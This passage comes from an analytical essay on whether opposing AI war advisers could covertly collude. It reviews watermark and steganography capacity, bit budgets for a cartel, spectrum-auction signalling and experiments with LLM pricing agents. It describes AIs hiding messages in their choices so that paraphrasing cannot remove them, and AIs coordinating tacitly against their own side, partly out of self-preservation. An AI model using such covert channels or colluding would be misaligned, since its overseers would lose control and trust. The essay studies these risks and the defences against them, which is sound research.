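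One program crossed the detection threshold after one game, two after two games, and the other three after four, eight and nine games. None of the unmarked copies crossed it in 100 games.

The researchers then strengthened the mark in one of the programs, Stockfish, by raising the bonus for green moves. The last column below shows how often a single marked game would look more suspicious than a single unmarked one, compared with 50% by chance.

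| Bonus for a green move (centipawns) | Change in Elo | Marked game looks more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +24.4 ± 31.0 | 77% |
| 1 | +10.4 ± 32.7 | 76% |
| 2 | +17.4 ± 29.6 | 85% |
| 5 | −24.4 ± 39.1 | 92% |
| 10 | −88.7 ± 41.7 | 96% |

Raising the bonus to as much as 2 centipawns made the mark easier to detect with no measurable loss of strength. At 10 centipawns, the marked program lost about 89 Elo points and scored 37.5 out of a possible 100 points. This is consistent with Barthelemy's work on chess positions, where the typical gap between the two best moves was about 10 centipawns. A bonus of that size often makes the program give up a better move.

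Kim and colleagues also explain why nobody can remove the mark from a game afterwards, whereas a paraphraser can remove one from text. A player cannot take a move back, the opponent can record the game, and the result counts as soon as the game ends. To disrupt the mark, someone has to interfere with each move before the program plays it.

However, the mark shows only whether this program played these moves, which is the same in every game. A sender could turn it into a crude message by using one set of labels for "yes" and another for "no", but would then need between one and nine games to send a single bit. The examiner can also read the mark only because the mark's designers supplied or published the key that generates the labels. The experiment doesn't show how two AIs from rival laboratories could come to share a key. If they did share a secret one, their signals would look random to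 outsiders.

### From a mark to a message

Other researchers have put longer messages into an AI's choices. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides a string of bits in the decisions of an AI agent, a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses what to do next, such as which software tool to use. The bits identify the agent's owner, and the method hides them without changing the agent's probability of choosing each option.

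Suppose an agent would choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The method treats this as a mixture of even choices. The agent takes the first option 20% of the time, chooses evenly between the first two another 20%, and chooses evenly among all three the remaining 60%. Together, these give the original probabilities. The hidden message determines the result of each even choice, and an even choice among *n* options carries close to log₂ *n* bits. Here, the agent sends about 1.1 bits per decision while choosing each option exactly as often as before.

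The string could be any message, so this is closer to what a cartel would need. But the receiver needs the secret key and must also know what the agent saw and how likely it was to choose each option. An owner who keeps the agent's logs has all of this. South's AI would have to reconstruct the preferences of North's AI from across the front, which would be very difficult unless both sides ran the same model on similar reports.

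*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information real agents' choices can carry. Five fairly small language models each worked through 600 tasks, choosing software tools step by step, and their choices could carry between 1.0 and 1.5 bits per step. That figure is rough because it depends on the method of measurement, and two ways of getting a model to state its probabilities gave results that barely agreed. The largest model had the lowest capacity, but one model is too few to establish that more capable agents have fewer free choices.

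Ji and colleagues also tested an equivalent of paraphrasing for actions, in which another model rewrote the name and description of each tool. Signals that depended on the exact tool mostly disappeared, and the detector recognised only 5% to 17% of the marked records. They then tied the signal to groups of tools with similar meanings, so that a renamed tool usually stayed in its group, and the detector recognised 49% to 66%. This change reduced the signal's capacity by half or slightly more, and sending the signal made the marked agents depart from their preferred choice in 17% to 28% of steps.

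If a program kept swapping one bridge for another, North's AI could likewise signal with the kind of target it chose, a bridge or a depot.

Ji and colleagues calculated that an agent would need at least 422 steps to transmit a 128-bit identifier at the error rate they measured after rewriting. That would be slow for a daily exchange of strikes, but a cartel may need far fewer bits.

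## How few bits a cartel needs

The members of a cartel must show each other that they are willing to bargain, choose one bargain among several, check that each member is keeping it, and renegotiate when circumstances change. If North's AI and South's AI already share a code, each of these tasks takes only a few bits.

### A budget for the war

Suppose North and South are fighting over three valleys, and each side's commanders reward their AI for holding ground. The AIs could agree that in each valley one of them will propose only weak attacks, so that both have successes to report. Each valley can go to either AI, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible divisions. The war will last another six weeks, and each AI proposes one strike a day, so each will propose 42.

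Showing willingness takes the most bits. The message is a single "yes", but the other AI must be able to distinguish it from ordinary strikes. Suppose the signal is a particular sequence of ten choices between two equally good targets. An honest adviser choosing at random would produce that sequence once in 1,024 attempts, so the signal uses ten bits of free choice. The Connect-4 programs used about the same standard.

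Whether ten bits are enough depends on how likely the receiver thought the signal was beforehand. If South's AI thought there was a 1% chance that North's AI would send this signal, seeing the sequence raises its estimate that the signal is genuine to about 91%. If it thought the chance was 0.01%, the same sequence raises the estimate to only about 9%, and North's AI would need 17 bits to raise it above 90%.

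Choosing among the eight divisions takes three bits, plus one for the other AI to accept or refuse.

Checking compliance may take no messages at all, because South's AI can see whether North has attacked in a valley. Checking is harder when the two AIs see different things. North's AI may know that its gunners missed, while South's AI knows only that shells landed in the wrong valley. Game theorists call this private monitoring, which means that each player has an imperfect view of what the other did and can't see the other's view. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) analyses a model in which players in this position need communication to cooperate. The budget therefore allows each AI one bit a week, for five weeks, to report whether it thinks the other has broken the bargain.

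Finally, suppose a flood makes one valley impassable. North's AI needs one bit to mark its change of behaviour as a new offer rather than a breach, and three more to choose a new division. South's AI needs one bit to reply.

| Job | Bits from North's AI | Bits from South's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Showing willingness | 10 | 10 |
| Choosing among eight divisions | 3 | 1 |
| Checking compliance for five weeks | 5 | 5 |
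| Renegotiating once | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 17 |

If each AI has eight near-equal targets a day, its 42 strikes can carry 126 bits, almost six times what North's AI needs. With only two near-equal targets a day and one strike in ten misread, the 42 strikes can in theory carry about 22 bits, which matches what it needs. But error-correcting codes approach a channel's capacity only over long messages, so North's AI would probably run out of strikes before finishing its message. It could save five bits by dropping the weekly reports and relying on what each AI sees.

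A more suspicious partner might add ten bits to these figures, and a second flood would add five between the two AIs. But the total would stay in the tens of bits, fewer than a computer uses to store an ordinary sentence.

### The small message criterion

A channel's capacity is a poor guide to its danger when such a short message can do harm. Moskowitz and Kang, working at the US Naval Research Laboratory, made this argument about computer security in *Covert Channels* (1994). Analysts had traditionally judged a covert channel by its capacity, the long-run rate at which someone could send a very long file, but a spy may want to send only a short one.

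They illustrated the point with a channel that slows down as it is used. The sender transmits one bit at a time, and the receiver always reads it correctly. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, and the average rate is

*n* / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick.

This falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet it transmits a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang's other example is a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but those 100 bits are more than twice the whole budget for the valleys.

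Moskowitz and Kang's remedy was a "small message criterion", to be used alongside capacity. The system's owner decides what leak to tolerate based on the message's length, how long it takes to arrive and how accurately it arrives. A ten-bit message may be harmless if it takes a week to arrive, but not if it takes a second. They gave no thresholds, since these depend on what the owner is protecting, but suggested a stricter criterion for more sensitive secrets.

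Suppose North finds a defence that cuts the capacity of its AI's strikes by 97%, from 3 bits each to 0.1. Over six weeks, the strikes could still carry about four bits, and three are enough to choose among the eight divisions. The defence would block the ten-bit signal of willingness, so it would work against two AIs that still had to signal their willingness to each other, but it might fail against two that already had. Paraphrasing has the same weakness. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, about three bits per kilobyte could survive it, which is also enough to choose a division.

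The AIs' need for accuracy can work in North's favour. If South's AI misreads one choice in ten and North's AI sends its three bits only once, all three arrive intact 73% of the time. South's AI would get all three right only 12.5% of the time by guessing, but 73% may still not be good enough if it could lose a valley through a misunderstanding.

### An offer in the price

On 28 October 1999, two German telephone companies divided ten blocks of radio spectrum between them after two rounds of bidding. The regulator was offering the blocks to the country's four mobile operators in a simultaneous ascending auction, in which the price of each block rises separately and no block is sold until bidding has stopped on all of them. To outbid a rival on a block, a company had to offer at least 10% more.

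*Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) describes the day of the auction in detail. Most people expected the bidding to last for days. It opened at 10:15 a.m. with a minimum bid of one million marks for a standard block. When the first results appeared, murmurs and whistles filled the press room because Mannesmann had bid far above the minimum on every block.

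Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Klemperer (2002) explains in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that adding the compulsory minimum raise of 10% to 18.18 gives 19.998, or almost exactly 20. If T-Mobil raised the price of the first five blocks to 20 million and left the others alone, each company would hold half the blocks at the same price.

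T-Mobil did just that in the second round, bidding a fraction over 20 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5. The two smaller operators, E-Plus and Viag Interkom, dropped out. Nobody bid in the third round, so the auction ended. T-Mobil paid about 200 million marks for its five blocks, and Mannesmann paid 216 million for the other five, one of which was larger than the rest.

One of T-Mobil's managers said afterwards that it had made no agreements with Mannesmann, but that it had interpreted the first bid "as an offer". The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, by contrast, had reported the opening bids as a surprise attack and wondered how T-Mobil would react. In an earlier draft of the paper, Klemperer (2000) wrote that, as he understood it, the bidders' behaviour was entirely legal.

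Mannesmann used its bids to do two of the cartel's four jobs at once. By bidding less on half the blocks, it showed that it was willing to share and which half T-Mobil could have. There are 252 ways to split ten blocks evenly between two firms, so picking one takes about eight bits, and T-Mobil's acceptance took one more. Checking took no extra messages, because the screen showed who held the high bid on every block. The threat took none either, because, as Klemperer points out, T-Mobil could see that if it kept bidding on blocks 6 to 10, Mannesmann would retaliate on blocks 1 to 5.

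Neither an air gap nor a paraphraser would have helped, because the regulator itself displayed the high bids and changing a figure would have changed the price.

Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, argue that the low price did not require collusion. Their argument depends on a rule that a bidder who had cut the number of blocks it was bidding for could not raise it again. Suppose two equally strong bidders each know what the blocks are worth to the other, and each extra block is worth less than the one before. Both can foresee that they will end up with five blocks each, however high they drive the price. Each therefore does best to settle for five immediately, while blocks are cheap. In a simplified model of the auction, Grimm and colleagues proved that this is the only possible outcome if neither bidder makes empty threats and each allows for a small chance that the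 other will make a mistake.

This is a serious alternative to Klemperer's reading, and the low price alone isn't enough to choose between them. But it leaves open which five blocks each company would take. Grimm and colleagues write that Mannesmann's opening bids served to drive out the small operators, to coordinate the division with T-Mobil and to signal the strategy. The bids therefore carried information in both accounts, which differ on whether the companies needed an understanding to keep the price down.

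### The missing codebook

The bit counts so far all assume that the receiver knows how to read the message. Three bits select one of eight divisions only if both AIs have the same eight in mind and number them in the same order. There are 40,320 ways to number eight items, so specifying the order could take about 15 more bits, five times as many as the message itself. If the AIs must also choose those eight from a hundred possible divisions, that adds about 37 bits. They can't send these extra bits to each other because they don't yet share a code for them.

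Two AIs with no code could try to build one by demonstration. North's AI might strike a certain kind of depot and then observe one of the eight divisions for a week, so that South's AI could connect the two. Seven such demonstrations would establish the code, since the eighth pairing follows by elimination, but they would take seven weeks and the war has only six left. South's AI would also have to recognize that the demonstrations were deliberate. Even among the students who played the coin game, who spoke the same language and shared every point they scored, most never found a code.

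The German companies needed so few bits because the auction already provided nearly everything else they needed to coordinate. Under the 10% rule, the lowest bid that could top 18.18 was about 20. The blocks were almost identical, and the regulator would assign their exact place in the spectrum only after the auction, so neither company had a reason to prefer one set of five to another. Each company had roughly 40% of the mobile market and none of this kind of spectrum, which made an equal split natural. According to Grimm and colleagues, each also had a good idea of what the blocks were worth to the other. Bidders in some American auctions hid licence numbers in the last digits of their bids, but Mannesmann didn't need such a code because it bid less on the blocks it was offering.

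A war has no 10% rule, and the two AIs may come from different laboratories and have learned from different data. For a first contact between such systems, 22 bits is probably much too few. The objection is weaker if both states use versions of the same model, which might number a list the same way without discussion. It is also weaker when the move itself shows what is being offered. For example, North's AI doesn't need a code for "the eastern valley" if it can stop attacking there.

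Even a signal that the receiver understands may not produce a bargain. In *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, Klemperer (2001) describes Germany's sale of twelve spectrum blocks in the summer of 2000. Each company could win two or three blocks. Once one bidder had dropped out, the remaining six could end the auction at a low price by settling for two blocks each. Mannesmann ended several of its bids with the digit 6, which observers took as a signal that it wanted this outcome.

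Deutsche Telekom, T-Mobil's parent company, kept raising the price anyway. It then gave up before any of the weaker companies had left, so all six won two blocks each and paid far more for them than they might have. The auction raised 94% as much per head as the British one, which had set records. Klemperer found Deutsche Telekom's behaviour surprising and reports that some observers wondered whether its majority owner, the German government, had influenced its aims. One final digit can carry at most 3.3 bits, which was apparently enough to signal a preference, but T-Mobil did not accept Mannesmann's offer as it had nine months earlier.

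### Bargains that need upkeep

The bargain between Mannesmann and T-Mobil in the 1999 spectrum auction only had to last until the next round of bidding. They never had to renegotiate it, because the spectrum was theirs once the auction closed. Two AIs at war would have to maintain their bargain while the front moved, weapons ran out and commanders changed their minds.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found that company cartels occasionally break up over cheating or poor monitoring, but that new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement to changing conditions are bigger challenges. Price wars often come from the bargaining that follows such changes. Cartels are more likely to survive if their organisation is flexible enough to adapt, but two AIs on opposite sides of a front would have no such organisation.

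Laboratory evidence also suggests that a few bits can start a bargain more easily than they can sustain one. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had people play a game in which they could sustain collusion if both understood that cheating would be punished. The most effective message was a credible threat, made before play began, to punish cheating. Players who had to choose from a limited set of messages made no credible threats, even though the set allowed for threats of punishment. In an earlier version of the paper, by Kühn and Cooper, collusion rose at first and then rapidly collapsed when players had a limited set of messages that left out conditional plans, whereas with free chat it declined at first and then recovered.

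The players were people, and two AIs might need less discussion to understand a threat. Still, the result suggests that the number of bits is not the only obstacle. A threat has the form "if you do this, I will do that", which is easy to say in words but hard to express through moves. Before Austria's spectrum auction in November 2000, Telekom Austria told the press that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks but would bid for a third if a rival did. The six bidders stopped soon after the bidding opened, with two blocks each. Without words or a code, North's AI could make the same threat only by waiting for South's AI to break the bargain and then retaliating.

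The AIs also have to renegotiate before punishment begins. When the flood closes one valley, North's AI needs four bits to propose a new division. With two near-equal targets a day and one strike in ten misread, sending them takes at least eight days. Until the message is complete, South's AI sees only that North's AI no longer keeps to the old division, and it may begin to punish. Two AIs with a slow channel might therefore never get the chance to renegotiate, which Cooper and Kühn found helped players to collude. Their finding contradicts some theories, which predict that punishment loses its deterrent effect if the parties can negotiate to avoid it.

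Capacity becomes a useful measure again when a bargain needs regular upkeep. Suppose there is one shock a month and each AI reports once a week. North's AI then has to send about two bits a week, or roughly 0.3 bits per strike. If North could limit the channel to 0.1 bits per strike, its AI would fall further behind every week. The same limit would only delay a bargain that the AIs have to make once. North's AI needs 13 bits to show willingness and choose a division, and it could send them in about 130 days if the war lasted that long.

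The AIs can also choose a bargain that takes few messages to maintain. An agreement to spare each other's power lines does not depend on where the armies are, whereas a division of three valleys becomes obsolete whenever the front moves. Each AI can also check the other's compliance by seeing whether its own side still has power. This agreement might gain the AIs less than a carefully adjusted division of the whole war, but after the first exchange it could last for months without another message.

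## Coordination with no message at all: evidence from AI pricing agents

The two AIs might even begin a bargain to spare each other's power lines without exchanging a message. Both run in computing centres that need electricity, and each can work out that the other needs it too. If each expects the other to hold back, both may do so from the first day of the war.

This is tacit coordination, in which parties act in concert without exchanging any message because each expects the same thing of the other. Paraphrasing and air-gapping stop information from passing between the AIs, as would a perfect block on the action channel, but none of these removes what the AIs already have in common, such as similar training, needs and views of the situation. The AIs can make the opening move without any information from the other side. They still need to monitor each other to keep a bargain going, so it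 helps North if South's AI cannot tell what North's AI has done.

### Choices that stand out

Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that each party expects the other to make. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would match one time in a hundred. But many people say 1, 50 or 100, and if everyone chose evenly among those three, they would match one time in three.

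Aharon and colleagues gave similar puzzles to more than 20 language models and compared the answers with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than the people did. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as the people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group. More reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled.

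Dividing three valleys is harder than naming a number, because the AIs are competing for them. Aharon and colleagues also tested a board game with this conflict, in which two players separately choose which of them should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, playing against the recorded choices of university students, did about as well as a fixed strategy of giving every disk to the nearer player. The same rule would give each AI the valley closest to its own border, but it might not settle who gets the middle one.

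### Two copies of one model

If North and South run copies of the same model, each AI can predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's place.

In the one-day version of the power-line game, striking earns more whatever the other AI does, so two unrelated AIs would both strike and get 1 point each. An AI facing a copy of itself might reason that they will choose alike, so each will get 3 points if they spare the power lines or 1 point if they strike. If *q* is the chance that they choose alike, sparing earns 3*q* points on average and striking earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so sparing is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

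Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Critics object that North's choice has no effect on South's, so striking still leaves North better off whatever South does. The answer matters less in a long war, because the threat of punishment can keep both sides to the bargain anyway. Copies would still have an advantage, because each could guess which bargain the other has in mind.

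Some copies of the same model behave almost identically. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had small, cheap models from four companies set prices in simulated markets with four sellers. Each model played 220 sellers. All 220 copies of Google's Gemini opened at 3.00 and all 220 copies of Anthropic's Claude at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Copies of the GPT and DeepSeek models varied widely, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee identical choices. The sellers also had the same instructions except for the firm's name, whereas two armies' AIs would read different reports about different troops.

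Making the same choice does not always help, either. In 4 of the 20 markets that had only Gemini sellers, every seller kept its price at 3.00 permanently. They would have earned the most together at 2.05, and at 3.00 each earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. In the valleys, two copies might both conclude that the eastern valley should be theirs.

Even so, researchers take the risk from copies seriously. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), a study of pricing programs, excludes pairs with identical or jointly trained strategies because they might collude for that reason alone.

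### From trial and error to language models

Most of the evidence on tacit coordination between AIs comes from simulated markets like Lee's. In each period the sellers set their prices at the same time, and a seller with a lower price takes customers from one with a higher price. When all sellers charge the competitive price, none can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price maximizes their combined profit. In the standard version with two sellers, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Undercutting a rival, like striking the power lines, brings an immediate gain but invites later retaliation.

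Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) put programs that use Q-learning, a form of trial and error, into this market. Such a program keeps a table of *Q*(*s*, *p*), its estimate of the long-run value of charging price *p* when the last period's prices were *s*. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

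Here *π* is the profit the program has just made, *s*′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is the value of the best price it could charge next. The number *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program tries many prices at random at first and gradually settles on those with the highest values.

These programs had no instructions to cooperate or to punish, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. If one program undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the high price over several periods. Economists disagree about what this shows. As Lee notes, some studies attribute such high prices to too little exploration, which means the programs may never have learned that undercutting is profitable.

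Q-learning also needs far more practice than a war would allow North's AI and South's AI. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of Q-learners until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations as they adopted pricing software. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

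Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two AI sellers the goal of maximising long-run profit. Each seller received all past prices and its own sales figures. The instructions did not explain how demand worked, identify the rival as a machine, or mention collusion or retaliation. Within 300 periods the sellers reached prices well above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions their combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions pointed out that lower prices sell more units.

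The aim of avoiding price wars helped cause the high prices. When Fish and colleagues reset a market to an earlier point and replaced a seller's notes with notes about avoiding price wars, the seller charged substantially more. The main results also held for the newer GPT-5.2 and for pairs of sellers that used different kinds of pricing agent.

The partner can be very simple. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period, the model matched the rule's price exactly. Both then made sales, so the rule raised its price and the model followed. They reached the highest permitted price in period 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows that a partner may only need to respond predictably.

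Larger groups do seem to find it harder to coordinate without messages. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers traded metal with five AI buyers in a market where the competitive price was $90. The sellers kept asking for more than $90 when they could message one another, but when they could not, they had stopped doing so after the first 10 of the 30 rounds. Two opposing AIs are a smaller group, and most pricing experiments have no buyers who haggle.

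### What breaks the pattern

Keppo and colleagues began with theory. Suppose that sellers who catch a deviation go back to the competitive price for good. Let *D* be a seller's profit from undercutting once, *C* its profit while the collusion lasts and *N* its profit under competition. Collusion can last only if each seller's weight on the future, *δ*, satisfies

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

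With the power-line points this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, which matches the earlier result for the chance of another day of war. If a deviation is detected only with probability *ρ*, the threshold becomes

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / [*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)],

which for the power lines is 1/(1 + *ρ*). If South's AI would notice only half of all strikes, the chance of another day has to be at least two-thirds.

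The theory predicts that collusion will weaken if one seller is short-sighted or cannot see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues tested this with versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They told patient sellers to value future profit and short-sighted ones to care only about the current period. They ran each set-up ten times for up to 1,000 periods, and counted prices as settled once they had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

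| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% | Yes |
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0% | Yes |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | Yes |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | Yes |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | Yes |
| Language model and trained Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | No |
| Language model and Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | No |
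| Three patient models | 2.00 | 36% | Yes |
| Four patient models | 1.63 | 11% | Yes |
| Five patient models | 1.51 | 3% | No |

(Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the final period, averaged over the runs.)

The last rows compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers are added, so collusion seems to fade more than it does. Lee, who used the same market, puts the competitive price at 1.33 for four sellers. Keppo's four sellers were about 23% above that, a markup at least as large as the pair's. The same formula gives about 1.31 for five sellers, who never settled on a common price but still charged roughly 15% more than that.

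The results from pairing a language model with a Q-learner also need careful interpretation. Prices never settled, which fits the idea that the Q-learner could not detect the model's attempts to cooperate. But when the Q-learner was still learning, the final price was 8% above the competitive level, about the same as for two language models when only one had access to its rival's prices.

Coordination was harder to disrupt with GPT-5-mini, a newer model. Two patient sellers settled 57% above the competitive price. They still settled 42% above it when only one could see its rival's prices, and 36% above it when one was short-sighted. Each figure comes from only five runs.

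Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can collude or compete depending on how its owner sets it up. Two sellers that read the full price history and chose a new price every period stayed near the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the history with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Combining both changes with less frequent decisions removed most of the excess.

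North could do something similar by giving its AI summaries of the enemy's strikes, or by telling it to care only about this week. Either change would make it a worse adviser, and neither is certain to work. In another single run, Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two sellers. That seller worked out from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, raised its prices after its rival did, and took 71% of the profit in the final 100 periods.

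### Is diversity a defence?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people too readily assume many powerful AIs would act as one. AIs can deceive people together only if every AI that could expose the deception cooperates. Drexler therefore expects collusion to be fragile when the AIs are numerous and differ in design, training, knowledge and roles. Developers can also limit communication between them and reward some for finding fault with others.

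This argument applies better to AIs that work for the same people than to AIs on opposite sides of a war. The basic example has only two AIs, with no third AI that gains by exposing them and no overseer who can reward South's AI for informing on North's. North could still apply the idea on its own side by asking several dissimilar AIs for proposals and comparing them.

One reply to Drexler, found in the forum post that predicted an alliance of AIs against humans, is that different aims would not stop AIs from coordinating. Another is that systems from different companies may not differ enough to prevent it. Lee's experiment tests the second reply directly.

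Lee scored each market's profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Markets with four copies of the same model averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers scored low because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed. Mixing models did not reliably lower the score. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers reached 0.92, the highest score. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could explain.

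Markets with one seller from each of the four companies scored much lower, at 0.02, and half of them ended close to competition. This is the experiment's best evidence for Drexler's view, but diversity may not be the reason for the low score. The GPT model kept changing its prices whoever it played against. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 markets with it, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Lee did not test three different models without GPT, so GPT's erratic pricing could account for much of the result.

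Other experiments support this. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of one model. In Keppo's experiment, a larger and a smaller model from the same family took longer to settle, but the larger one eventually led on price and the smaller one followed. A difference in how the systems learn, as between a language model and a Q-learner, seems to disrupt coordination more than a difference in brand or size. But an army that wants a capable adviser is unlikely to choose a Q-learner just to differ from its opponent.

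### Would enemies field similar systems?

Two great powers would probably each use a system from their own laboratories. Smaller states are more likely to rent or download one, and Iran has reportedly already used commercial models in its war with the United States. Any army can run an openly available model such as the one Keppo and colleagues used, so neither North nor South could be sure of choosing a different model without knowing which one the other had.

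Models with different names can also be related. The main model in Keppo's experiment combined DeepSeek's reasoning methods with a model from a different family, Qwen. Keppo and colleagues point out that language models' training text includes textbook accounts of competition and oligopoly. Two unrelated models may therefore have learned the same ideas about price wars, and perhaps about focal points, from the same books.

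A shared supplier could make the two AIs more alike by sending both the same instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of such instructions. Two GPT-5.2 sellers competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. Another AI then read both sellers' records and rewrote a page of advice they shared, to raise profits. It repeated this three times. Tian forbade it to name specific prices or use the advice to pass secrets.

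By the third round, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of monopoly profit. The final advice was to keep a stable position relative to the other seller's price, avoid matching it exactly, and stop testing higher prices after a few weak results. The behaviour carried over to four new markets. The advice made the coordination more stable, but total profit did not change significantly. The AI that wrote the advice had seen both sellers' records, whereas two opposing armies would not give their logs to the same supplier.

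### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. One was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. Another was a system of damages, which reduced a seller's profit by

*φ* × *X*,

where *φ* is the chance of detection, which rises with the average price, and *X* is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The sellers saw their reduced profits but not the formula. The remaining remedy was a third seller whose prices varied at random around the old competitive level.

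The scores below run from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. Each remedy had seven runs, all using the version of the instructions that had produced the higher prices.

| Remedy | Average score | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller worked best, but it also added ordinary competition, and Garra's experiment can't separate the effect of that competition from the seller's effect on coordination between the other two. Damages also worked well, bringing prices close to the competitive level without pushing them below it.

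Damages would be hard to replicate in a war. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, so it knew how much each seller was overcharging. North does not know how often an honest AI would propose a strike on South's power lines, so it cannot tell how much to penalise its own AI for holding back. The closest equivalent to the third seller might be strikes that officers choose without consulting the AI.

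Telling pricing agents not to collude is easy, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the sellers' average price dropped from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. But Lee reports that in the *Institutional AI* experiments, a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

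Pressure from an AI's own side can also cancel out a warning. In Agrawal's metal market, the average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could talk freely. It fell to $86.24 when an overseer read their messages and threatened to revoke their licences. When the sellers' chief executive also threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep its profit margins healthy, the average rose above $96, with or without the overseer. In a war, an instruction not to collude would compete with whatever else the commanders reward. The instruction would also do little to stop an AI already willing to work against its own side.

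### The missing common prize

The pricing experiments show that AIs can find a profitable pattern without talking. But in all these markets, an AI seller that colludes is following its instructions to make money for its owner, so the experiments provide very little evidence about whether an AI would betray its own side to do so.

The sellers can also both gain in an obvious way, by raising prices. Each sees its exact profit after every period and can assume that the other wants profit too. In a war, there is no such obvious way for both sides to gain, so a move is harder to interpret. If North's AI spares the power lines, South's AI might take this for a goodwill gesture, a shortage of shells or a plan to capture the lines intact.

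The closest laboratory parallel to dividing territory is an experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate. Two firms run by language models sold the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. The difference in costs indicated which firm should take which product, much as distance did in the board game. Two armies' AIs might use supply lines in the same way, but these firms, too, were pursuing the profit their instructions called for.

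The power-line bargain could start without a message only if both AIs had an interest that their sides never gave them, such as staying switched on. Each would also have to think the other probably shared that interest before seeing any sign of it.

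## Understandings between enemies in war and negotiation

Soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War wanted to stay alive, an interest their commanders never gave them. At many places along the 500-mile line, Allied units and the Germans opposite them reached an understanding that neither would shoot to kill. The high commands on both sides wanted to stop these "live and let live" truces, but for a long time they failed.

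The sociologist Tony Ashworth studied the truces through diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and some French and German material. According to Pan Macmillan's summary of his book *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, small-scale fighting made up 90% of soldiers' time in combat and left them choices that a great battle did not. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) presents Ashworth's findings as a repeated game.

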